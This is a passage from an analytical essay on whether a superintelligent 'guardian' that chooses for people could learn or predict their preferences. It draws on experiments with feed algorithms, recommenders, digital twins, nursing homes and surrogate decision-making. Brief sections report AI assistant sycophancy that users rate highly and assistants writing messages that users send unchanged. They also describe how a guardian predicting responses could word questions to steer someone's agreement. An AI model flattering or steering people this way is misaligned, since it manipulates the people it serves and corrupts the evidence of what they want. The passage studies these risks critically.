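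Some users may deliberately resist a recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who respond actively to that influence. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher (2025) studies users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences, and finds conditions under which they do better by adapting their response than by following a fixed policy, even though they consume less content. Maria could protect her preferences this way with a music service, but not with a guardian that had already booked the holiday.

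These models differ mainly in what they assume about people, and mathematics alone can't show which assumption is right. *Stay or Stray* (2026) adds some evidence from a commercial music service, where it found a high correlation between how well recommendations matched users' preferences and how many users left. This fits Krueger's assumption that people who like what they see use a service more. But its model keeps each user's preferences fixed, so it doesn't test whether recommendations change them.

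## What experiments with people show about steered and removed choice

Simulated users change their tastes because programmers wrote them to do so. Experiments with people can show whether real recommendations have the same effect, but few measured preferences directly. A film service might get Maria to watch more westerns, which changes her behaviour. It might convince her that she would enjoy a particular western, which changes her beliefs. It changes her preferences only if she comes to rank westerns above comedies when she knows both. Each of these can change without the others, so it matters which of them an experiment measured.

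### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest had been using the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

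Switching on the algorithm made people's opinions more conservative. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. About 25% of those who moved called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

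Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. An earlier experiment during the 2020 election also found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had already influenced people and that this influence continued after they switched it off. They collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before, so their chronological feed still contained posts from accounts that the algorithm may have introduced to them.

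The researchers also found that after people had spent seven weeks on the algorithm, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This is good evidence that the algorithm's effects on the feed would have persisted if people had switched back. The evidence that their opinions would have stayed changed is weaker, because nobody surveyed them again after a period without the algorithm. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it over the default, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these people may have reacted differently for a reason the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

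The ranking of policy priorities is this experiment's closest measure of preferences. The other survey answers mix preferences with beliefs about current events, and following an account is behaviour. The experiment is still relevant to guardians, because a guardian might try to test its own influence by handing decisions back for a while. Suppose Maria's guardian lets her book her own holidays for one summer, and she books the mountains, just as it would have. This could mean that the guardian never changed her taste, or that she now has mountain boots, walking friends and a favourite hostel from holidays it booked, which she would still have during a summer without it.

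### Hostile posts and slanted videos

Other researchers have changed what a feed contains without replacing the whole algorithm. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model scored political posts for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension altered some people's feeds for a week, moving hostile posts down in one experiment (727 participants) and adding more of them in another (529 participants). Each experiment included a control group.

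People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gives the shift as two points. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American attitudes, though it is a small shift on the scale.

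Nobody knows how long the effect lasted, because the final survey came the day after the experiment ended. People's anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, by around four or five points out of 100, but these changes had disappeared by the final survey. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising too far from an experiment run during the most heated part of a campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

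About three-quarters of participants said the extension had no noticeable effect on their experience of X. It also didn't significantly change how often they liked or reposted things, or how long they spent on the site. A company that looked only at those measures would not have known that it had changed how its users felt about the opposing political party.

Liu, Hu and colleagues found much less movement on YouTube. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), they built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some people, two recommendations took the same side as the last video and two took the other side, while for others the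 split was three to one in favor of the same side. People watched up to five videos, in sessions that averaged 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and the share of conservative videos that conservatives chose by 12 points. But people's opinions about the policies hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were both in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have detected anything much bigger. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing, or on a small group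 of unusually susceptible people.

A system that inferred people's politics from what they watched would have recorded a large shift in these experiments, although their opinions barely changed. Picking at random from the slanted recommendations would have raised the share of videos on the opening video's side by about 12 percentage points, simply because more of them were on offer. People's own leanings had a smaller effect, and they chose videos that agreed with them only 4 or 5 percentage points more often than they would have at random.

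Moderates could not choose their opening video, and it mattered more than the slanted recommendations did. Those who got a liberal video ended up with noticeably different opinions from those who got a conservative one. In each of the first three experiments, the estimated effect was two or three times as large as the smallest effect of the slanted recommendations that the researchers could reliably have detected. But the opening videos took opposite sides, while the two sets of recommendations differed by only one video in four. The opening video also influenced which recommendations came next. The comparison therefore isn't a fair test of whether imposed videos change people more than recommended ones do.

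The fourth experiment removed choice by assigning people a whole sequence of videos, which either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. It compared two assigned sequences, so it does not show what difference choosing for oneself makes.

### Films, songs and ratings

Opinions about gun control may not behave like tastes in films, food or holidays. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues studied film recommendations on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films that the system predicted she would like most and randomly divided them into three matched groups of 250. The system recommended films from only one group. The researchers asked her about films from that group and a second group, but not the third. They followed about a thousand users for six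 months.

Users watched 1.2% of the films that the researchers left alone, about 1.4% of those the researchers only asked them about, and about 3% of those in the recommended group. So recommendations did more than remind people that a film existed. When a user was unsure about a film, a recommendation made her more certain about it and moved the rating she expected to give closer to the system's prediction. She was also more likely to look up the film's details.

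Aridor and colleagues measured behaviour and beliefs. They assumed that each user had a fixed taste but was uncertain how it applied to a film she hadn't seen, so they did not test whether recommendations change tastes. Their results fit the idea from Plott's work that people discover what they like through experience. On average, the ratings people expected to give matched the ratings they gave after watching. In this case, the recommender seems to have helped people find films they would like, and it gained information about them in the process.

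A guardian could copy part of this method. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes regularly asking people what they expect of films they have not watched, and treats the answers as useful data for understanding their choices. Maria's guardian could ask her how much she would enjoy Lisbon, the Alps and a beach before booking any of them, and so recover some of what it would have learned from her choice. But the MovieLens researchers could measure the effect of recommendations only because users remained free to watch other films. A guardian that picked every film Maria saw could not measure its own effect this way, because she would never watch a film it had not picked.

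Asking people afterwards is less reliable if they know the system's prediction. *Is seeing believing?* reports that users tended to shift their film ratings towards the prediction shown on the screen, even when it was wrong, and warns that such ratings may be less useful for later recommendations. (Aridor's survey did not display the prediction, which avoids part of the problem.) *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* examined the same kind of influence in three laboratory experiments, two of which asked people about television programmes straight after watching. Carlson School of Management (2015) summarises this research by Gedas Adomavicius and his colleagues as showing that people tend to report inflated preferences.

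An inflated rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone's preferences have changed. Maria might enjoy a programme as much as she would have otherwise, but give it four stars instead of three because the screen said four. The system's record of her taste would then be wrong. What people will pay is closer to a measure of their preferences. In one experiment in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for a song, even after the researchers accounted for their musical preferences. Because the recommendations were random, they contained no information about whether the person would like the song. But it is unclear whether people wanted these songs more or had only changed their opinion of how good they were.

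### Conversations with AI assistants

An AI assistant can influence people more directly than a list of films, because it can argue, reassure and answer objections. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used experiments with 1,401 people to test what happens when people and AI systems learn from each other. In one experiment, people looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were on average happier or sadder. Their judgments were slightly biased towards sadness. An AI system trained on those judgments was more biased, and people who then worked with that system became more biased too. The effect was larger than when people interacted with other people, and participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them.

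These experiments measured judgments about things like faces, where the researchers knew the right answer and could see people moving away from it. If an assistant and Maria gradually talked each other into a love of hiking, nobody could check her answers against a correct one, so it would be harder to spot the drift or say whether it was a mistake.

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025) that a similar loop could affect whole societies. Language models learn from what people write, people take ideas from the models, and later models learn from what those people write. Qiu and colleagues expect this to entrench existing beliefs, including false ones, and to make people's views less varied. They simulated the loop with AI agents and also analysed records of real conversations with GPT models. After the release of some new versions, the variety of concepts in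 users' messages dropped and stayed lower. The simulation shows that the loop is possible. The conversation records show a change in users' behaviour but not that the loop caused it, because a new version may also attract different users or encourage people to use it for different tasks.

Anthropic's study of its own assistant, "Who's in Charge?" (2026), comes closer to the concern about guardians. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation might distort a user's picture of reality, lead them to value judgments that are not really theirs, or get them to act against their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude wrote an entire message to a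 partner or relative and the user apparently sent it unchanged.

The low rate is reassuring, although a company with many millions of users could still have a large number of severe cases. Users also gave *higher* approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, which is more worrying for a guardian. If a guardian relied on approval to tell whether it was respecting what Maria wants, it might learn to replace her judgment more often. However, Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm and users' ratings in transcripts and did not follow anyone's values over time, so they could not show that anyone's preferences had changed.

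Experiments on sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, suggest the same thing. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* reports that Myra Cheng and colleagues, in a 2026 paper in *Science*, found that sycophantic answers can make people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or to repair it, while making them trust and prefer the assistant more. This shows that people can like an adviser more when it advises them badly. But the experiments measured people's intentions and their attitude to the assistant, so they don't show that people came to care less about their friends.

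### When staff make the daily choices

Staff in institutions often decide when residents get up, what they eat and how they spend the afternoon. Residents are therefore a closer comparison for people with guardians than users of feeds and assistants, who still make their own decisions. However, the best-known studies of residents are old and have serious weaknesses.

In "When in Doubt, Say Yes" (1981), Carol Sigelman and colleagues examined whether people in this position can tell an interviewer what they want. They interviewed people with intellectual disabilities, many of whom lived in institutions. They asked some questions in opposite forms, such as whether the person was usually happy and, later, whether she was usually sad. Many people said yes to both, and also to questions whose answer was plainly no. This tendency, which psychologists call acquiescence, was stronger among people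 with lower IQs.

The study measured how people answer questions, not what they prefer, but it still matters to anyone who relies on satisfaction reports. If a resident would say she likes any food that staff ask about, they learn nothing about her taste from her answer. The vague reports in the model of Maria's holidays were still useful because they varied with her taste. The resident's answers don't vary with hers, so asking more often would not help.

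But Sigelman's results do not show that having others decide for you causes acquiescence. Intellectual disability can make questions harder to follow, and it is also a reason why people were in institutions. Mick Finlay and Evanthia Lyons argued in 2002 that people often say yes because a question is complicated or unclear. In 1996, Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki had put more of the blame on interviewers. They found in interview transcripts that interviewers often rephrased a question until the person gave the answer they seemed to expect. If these critics are right, a patient guardian that asked clear questions might avoid much of the problem. Sigelman's group also found that people showed less of this bias when asked to pick between two answers than when asked a yes-or-no question. "Would you rather have soup or salad?" is more informative than "Was the soup nice?", but if the kitchen then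 serves whichever the resident names, she has made the choice herself.

In 1976, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the most famous experiment on giving people back their choices, with 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves and could decide how to arrange their rooms and spend their time. They could also pick a plant to look after and choose which of two evenings to watch a film. He told residents on the other floor that the staff were responsible for making them happy. The staff gave each of them a plant, watered it for them and told them which evening they would see the film.

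Three weeks later, the residents with more choice said they were happier and more active, and more of them went to the film. Nurses judged that 93% of this group had improved overall and that 71% of the other group had become more debilitated. When Rodin and Langer returned after eighteen months, 7 of the 47 residents with more choice had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others.

The study's design cannot support strong conclusions, though the results are striking. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two conditions, so other differences between the floors, such as staff mood, could have affected the results. The first group also got a talk about responsibility along with the choices, so we can't tell which helped. The difference in deaths is suggestive at best. Rodin and Langer had to publish a correction to their statistical test, and a standard comparison of the two death rates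 gives a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual threshold. Even that calculation treats the residents as if they had been assigned individually rather than by floor.

An experiment by Richard Schulz in the same year suggests that choice itself may not have produced the benefit. Students visited residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits would happen, some only knew the times in advance, some received surprise visits and some received none. Residents who knew the times in advance did about as well as those who chose them, and both groups did better than the rest. A guardian could give Maria that benefit just by telling her its plans. But Schulz had only forty participants, so he could easily have missed a modest benefit of choosing.

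These nursing-home studies measured residents' health, mood and activity, which are parts of a person's interests on almost any view, but not their preferences. If the results are sound, they support the older objection that people suffer when others decide for them, but they support the argument about lost knowledge only indirectly. A resident who has become passive goes to fewer films, makes fewer requests and has less to say when asked what she wants, so the staff have less to learn from. Langer and Rodin also never found out which evening the second-floor residents would have picked for a film.

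### From steering to removing

MovieLens users left about 97% of the films in the recommended group unwatched during the six months. In one of the YouTube experiments, moderates who began with a conservative video stopped watching about five minutes sooner if they got slanted recommendations rather than balanced ones. By ignoring recommendations or leaving early, people limit how much the system changes what they see and give it evidence about themselves. Maria could do neither if she could not refuse what her guardian picked.

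A guardian might not change Maria's preferences more than a recommender does, because some of a recommender's influence depends on people making choices. The X algorithm's effects probably lasted because users decided to follow the accounts it showed them. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people may respond especially strongly to posts from those accounts because they chose them. Similarly, when people in Sharot's holiday experiments knew that a computer had picked for them, their ratings did not change significantly. If Maria knows that her guardian booked her trip to the Alps, she may enjoy it without ever coming to think of herself as someone who likes mountains, or she might resent it. The experiments on feeds can't settle whether a guardian would change her preferences more, because everyone in them could still choose.

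A guardian would also have different motives, because it is supposed to act for the person's good, while companies generally design feeds to hold people's attention. This makes some of the findings less relevant, such as the X algorithm's promotion of political activists. But MovieLens had no commercial reason to push particular films, and its recommendations still changed what people believed and watched. Good intentions would not stop a guardian from influencing the evidence it relies on, though they might give it a reason to correct for that influence.

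These experiments may differ from guardianship most in duration. They lasted between about twenty minutes and six months, while a guardian might make decisions for decades. The small effects on YouTube do not show that years of slanted recommendations would be harmless. Scaling up the 0.12 standard deviations from seven weeks on X to cover a decade would also be wrong, since people may shift a little and then stop. McCord's constitutional drift concerns the effects of many years of advice, and none of these studies ran long enough to test it.

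In the institutional studies, by contrast, staff really did make decisions for residents, often for years, but these studies can't separate the effects of losing choices from those of living a dull life. The residents were old or disabled, and the staff had limited time and gave nearly everyone the same meals and routines. A resident who became withdrawn might have been reacting to the dullness rather than to the loss of choice. A guardian that arranged an interesting life for each person could avoid the dullness and still take away the choices.

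A better test would randomly assign people to choose for themselves or have a system choose for them, then compare what the two groups want. The MovieLens researchers' method could be adapted for this. For a year, one group would pick a film every week, while a system picked films for the other group with no option to swap. Afterwards, everyone would choose freely from the same list of new films. The researchers would then compare the two groups' choices, not just measure how well the system predicted the second group's.

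## Whether a superintelligence could predict the choices it prevents

A defender of guardianship can accept that people form some preferences by choosing, but deny that a guardian must lose knowledge of what they want by choosing for them. If the guardian can predict what Daniel would have picked at nineteen, and what he would have come to want by thirty, it doesn't have to watch him choose. This is the most serious objection to the argument, because it accepts the psychology and disputes only the premise that no other evidence fully replaces what is lost. Buchanan's claim that such a prediction is logically impossible is disputed, so the argument needs a better reply.

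### What digital twins get right

Researchers have begun to test a modest version of this idea with digital twins, language models that each receive detailed information about one person and then answer questions as she would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about her life and views, and then filled in surveys. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to predict each person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family.

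| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

People matched their own earlier answers only about 80% of the time, so nobody should expect a twin to do much better. The best-informed twin closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and that 80%. More material of the same kind might not add much, since deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered the interview twin's accuracy only to 67.1%.

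An earlier version of this study is often cited for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers the twins got right. On the latest numbers, the same calculation gives 92% for the best-informed twin, but it also gives 75% for a method that ignores the person and always picks the most popular answer.

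Other twins have done worse. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Each prediction was scored by how close it came to the person's answer, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 earned 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model given no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers averaged 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was only 0.20, so the twins barely predicted who would answer higher than whom.

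These twins had looked better in their first test. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reported that they matched people's answers with about 72% accuracy, compared with 82% when people answered the same questions again. But Peng and colleagues note that this test did not compare them with twins given only demographic facts. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that, on personality questionnaires, a model can keep its average error low by staying close to the population average.

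Park and colleagues checked for this problem. Their demographic twins agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time. Twins built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. Their model was newer, and their questions were closer to what people had discussed in the interviews, so it is hard to say which explains the better result. Either way, language models can now predict things about individuals that their age, income and politics do not reveal, and a superintelligence could presumably predict much more.

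Participants also played five economic games with real money, including one in which they decided how much to give to someone else. The best-informed twins predicted these choices no better than simpler methods did. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by an average of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. When people repeated the games, their own choices were off by 0.21. The twins' choices were more calculated to earn money than the participants' were. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal someone's values without showing how she acts on them under a particular set of incentives. That should worry a guardian, because people's preferences about how to trade one good thing for another are probably the ones that depend most on choosing.

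All these tests are also easier than the guardian's task. They only require predicting what a person who runs her own life thinks now or will do in the next few minutes. *Identity from the Outside* observes that even the best evidence on twins is not longitudinal, meaning that nobody followed people over time. The guardian would have to predict what someone would want if she had spent the past ten years making her own choices, and no twin has been tested on that.

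### Observed choices against written instructions

A guardian could also ask people for instructions and follow them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this with learning from their choices. In the study, 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them later. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted their choices in 13 new pairs, using either their earlier choices or their instructions.

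The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, the agent that read the instructions 71%, and an agent with no information about the person 65%. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as the choices weren't easy ones. When Claude wrote the instructions after seeing all 13 choices, it did about as well as with the choices themselves. Written instructions could therefore convey the information, but people had trouble supplying it. They also had trouble telling which method suited them. Among people for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, which is not significantly better than chance.

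A guardian that relies on people's instructions instead of their choices therefore has slightly worse evidence. The difference might be larger under real guardianship, because these participants could look back at their own choices while they wrote, and someone who had never chosen would have less to describe. It could also be smaller, because the participants' instructions averaged only 239 characters, and a guardian could ask follow-up questions for hours.

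Two choices were as useful as a set of instructions, so a defender of guardianship can say that a guardian needs to see very few choices. But a standard economic model of people's attitude to risk predicted the new lottery choices as well as Claude did, which suggests that one fairly simple trait explains much of the behaviour. A guardian who saw two of Daniel's career choices would learn much less about how he weighs night shifts against a secure income.

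*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examined the harder choice of which patient should receive a donated kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got about 82% right in the version where people had to pick one patient. The language models had failed to use information in the examples, so a better system could probably predict more from them, but it would still need the person to make those 20 decisions first.

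### Patients who can no longer say

Doctors already face a version of the guardian's problem when a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia. Under the law or medical ethics of many countries, relatives should decide as the patient would have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the counterfactual question: what would the patient have decided in her present circumstances if she were able to?

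Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical questions, mostly about life-saving treatment. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. In *I Wish I Knew*, 667 Swiss adults over fifty scored an average of 5.1 out of 11 on their partner's end-of-life preferences.

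*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports an early attempt to do better, using models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time and did better than the people's partners. This result is modest, but it supports the defender's point that a predictor only has to beat the alternatives. The alternative for an unconscious patient is a relative's guess, but Maria is awake and able to decide, so the alternative is her own decision.

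Patients also differ from Daniel because they had formed their views before anyone had to guess them. However, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. It warns that a model may capture what someone now thinks about a future illness but not what she will think once she has it.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a model trained on a patient's own messages and writing would help. If these contain evidence of what she wanted, doctors and relatives can read it. If they don't, the model at best uses patterns from other people and presents them as hers. This division is too strict, because a model can infer things that nobody wrote down. In Park and colleagues' interviews, the transcript contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and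 some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, a model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. But such inferences rely on general knowledge of how people live, and a guardian could learn what people choose only from people who still made choices.

### Checking the predictions

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Suppose Daniel's guardian gives a 70% chance that a young man like him would choose joinery over nursing. To check that number, someone has to see what such young men choose.

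In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the kind of personal model that Marchegiani criticises, but they admit that nobody can fully check its predictions for incapacitated patients. There may be no record of what the patient wanted, and she can't say now. She may die, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed her. Earp and colleagues recommend testing predictors on people who can still decide, using hypothetical cases, and where possible on patients shortly before they lose capacity. This is sensible in medicine, where there will always be plenty of such people. If guardians made most decisions for most people, fewer people would be used to making their own choices, so there would be fewer to test the predictors on.

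The twin research gives a rough idea of how much other people's answers help in predicting a person's choices. An open-weight model (one that anyone can download) scored 69.0% when it had a person's interview and surveys. After Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' answers to the same questions, it scored 75.2%. Claude scored 72.8% without that training, so using a stronger model closed more than half of the gap. The defender can reasonably expect a superintelligence to need other people's answers even less. However, Claude had learned from text by people who mostly ran their own lives, and text from a population under guardians would contain less about choosing.

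The comparison group wouldn't have to be large. If 70% of young men like Daniel would choose joinery, a random sample of 100 free choosers would estimate that share with a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 with an error of about 1.5 points. Free choosing could therefore become quite rare before there were too few people to sample. The remaining free choosers would probably be unusual, which is more worrying. They might be people who had refused a guardian, and they would be choosing among workplaces full of people who hadn't. Old records would help for a while, but they would contain nothing about jobs that appeared after people stopped choosing their own jobs. Carroll's simulated recommender system had the same problem when it pushed users far from the data behind its estimates.

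Calibration is also weak evidence of knowledge about individuals. A guardian that gave every young man in Daniel's group the same 70% could be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything that sets Daniel apart. In the economic games, Park's specially trained models had lower average errors than the twins partly because they predicted the same answer for nearly everyone.

Perhaps a guardian could test its model of Daniel on small things he still decides, such as what he says next in a conversation. Success would be some evidence that the model was good in general. But the guardian would have to assume, without being able to check, that a model that predicts his conversation also predicts which career he would have chosen.

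### The many lives Daniel might have led

In some cases there may be no single fact about what a person would have chosen. Suppose the guardian had left Daniel to choose and he had spent his week in the workshop. He might have worked beside a joiner who loved the trade, or beside one who was impatient to retire. His day on the ward might have been quiet or terrible. These accidents could have decided which career he preferred, but they don't depend on what Daniel is like, so a guardian could know everything about him and still not know which of them would have happened.

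Even if Molina was right that there is a truth about what Daniel would freely do in each situation, "if the guardian had left it to him" doesn't fully describe a situation. It leaves open who else would have been in the workshop and, over a longer period, whom he would have met and married.

Small uncertainties add up quickly when each choice affects the next. If the guardian predicts each of ten such choices with 95% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it has about a 60% chance of predicting all ten correctly. For twenty choices, the chance falls to about 36%. Some of these errors won't matter, since different choices can lead to much the same outcome.

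The defender can answer that the guardian should predict a range of likely outcomes instead of a single one. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, develops a similar idea. It grants that different events would lead the same person in very different directions. It then proposes considering all the histories a person might have lived, except those in which something rewrites his brain, and perhaps those that contain superintelligent AIs or extremely skilled swindlers. Unlike any single history, the whole collection does not depend on what happened to occur, and the post suggests using it as the standard for what that person would legitimately decide.

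This helps when the histories agree. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, another LessWrong post, raises the possibility that a person's paths of reflection fall into clusters that end in roughly the same values. If Daniel came to prefer joinery in 97 of every 100 histories, we would know, for practical purposes, what he would have wanted.

If the histories split 55 to 45, however, the guardian can know the split exactly and there is nothing more to know. Averaging the histories would not help. If half of Maria's possible histories ended with a taste of 10 for mountain holidays and half with −10, the average would be 0, and a holiday chosen to match it would suit none of them. A defender might reply that Daniel would have been happy as either a nurse or a joiner, so the guardian does no harm by picking one. That may be right, but the guardian claimed to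 decide for Daniel because it knew that nursing was better for him. It cannot know that from his own preferences if they would have split almost evenly.

The guardian would also have to decide which histories to count. The answer might be nursing only if the guardian includes histories in which Daniel's father bullies him. A guardian free to choose the histories could therefore influence the answer, much as the child in Armstrong's example could choose her career by choosing which parent to ask. The LessWrong post acknowledges this problem and proposes leaving such questions mostly to decisions that the person makes inside the histories. This is circular, because the histories would help determine which histories count. The post says the process should reach a stable answer but doesn't show that it would, or that there would be only one.

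### Simulating a life in order to predict it

The defender may hope to avoid these problems by using data from Daniel's brain. A good enough scan might reveal a preference he was hiding by picking up the dread of night shifts that he has never mentioned. But to learn what patterns of brain activity mean, researchers need people whose choices they can observe, so the problem of checking predictions returns. And if Daniel has not yet formed a preference, the guardian would have to simulate his brain going through a week in the workshop and an argument with his father, and see what the simulated brain came to want.

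Some LessWrong contributors think this would defeat the purpose. They argue that what a person can say she wants now is not her final view, because she would want to work out something better, and working it out could be a lot like living a life. Predicting where a very long life leads might be impossible without simulating it in detail, but a simulation that detailed could matter morally as much as the life itself. It would also have to include other people, since Daniel's development depends on his father, his workmates and whoever he marries.

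If they are right, the guardian hasn't spared anyone the choices, because it has created someone very like Daniel who makes them and suffers if they turn out badly. To estimate a spread of outcomes, it might have to do this a thousand times. Anyone who supports guardianship because it protects people from their own mistakes would find that hard to accept.

The argument's claim that prediction requires a detailed simulation is weak. Life insurers predict death rates quite well without simulating anyone, and whether Daniel would have lasted as a joiner might depend mainly on his back and his patience. The claim that the simulation would matter morally is also weak, since philosophers disagree about whether a computer model of a person could have experiences. The argument therefore leaves the guardian with a trade-off between crude predictions that harm no one and detailed ones that might. It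 doesn't rule out a model accurate enough to be useful and simple enough to be harmless. The argument is strongest for long-range predictions about one person, where the result depends on what he thinks and notices along the way.

*Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* is more optimistic about simulated lives. Its author thinks a person could keep real influence over the world through them, even if those lives existed only in a superintelligence's imagination, but admits that most readers may find this too transhumanist. On that view, a guardian that consulted Daniel's simulated histories would still be relying on choices that Daniel made, so appealing to simulations concedes much of the argument about lost knowledge.

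The other LessWrong post draws a related distinction between predicting a decision and making it. A superintelligence might know beforehand what Daniel will decide, but the decision is still his. Several commenters objected that if a system can predict how someone will respond to anything it shows them, it can also work backwards from a chosen response and show them whatever produces it. One compared this to boiling a kettle, where a person can control the result without directing each molecule.

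The commenters have identified a practical problem for guardians, whatever one thinks about free will. A system that gets better at predicting the choices it prevents could also get better at steering the choices it allows. Suppose the guardian asks Daniel at thirty whether its reconstruction of his other life seems right to him. It would already be able to predict which wording would make him agree. His agreement would be good evidence only if the guardian had not used that prediction to word the question.

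### Where prediction can stand in for choice

The objection is strong when the person's preferences are settled and the guardian rarely intervenes. If Maria has handled her own money for decades, a guardian that blocks one bad investment could probably predict what she would have done with that investment a week later, without modeling every life she might have led. It could also keep learning from her other choices and correct its model before intervening again.

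Daniel's guardian can't get the same benefit by making one short prediction after another. Each prediction would start from the Daniel who became a nurse because the guardian enrolled him, so even a long series of accurate predictions would teach the guardian little about the life Daniel would have had otherwise.

The guardian's rough reconstruction of the life Daniel did not live might still be better than anyone else's. Daniel's father could not estimate well how likely his son was to be happy as a joiner, and at nineteen Daniel probably couldn't either. If Daniel ended up hating the workshop in nearly all the plausible histories, the guardian would have a real reason to think joinery was wrong for him, even though it never saw him try it. It would have much less reason to think so if the result depended on who happened to be working at the next bench.

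## Which preferences count as a person's interests when the guardian shapes them

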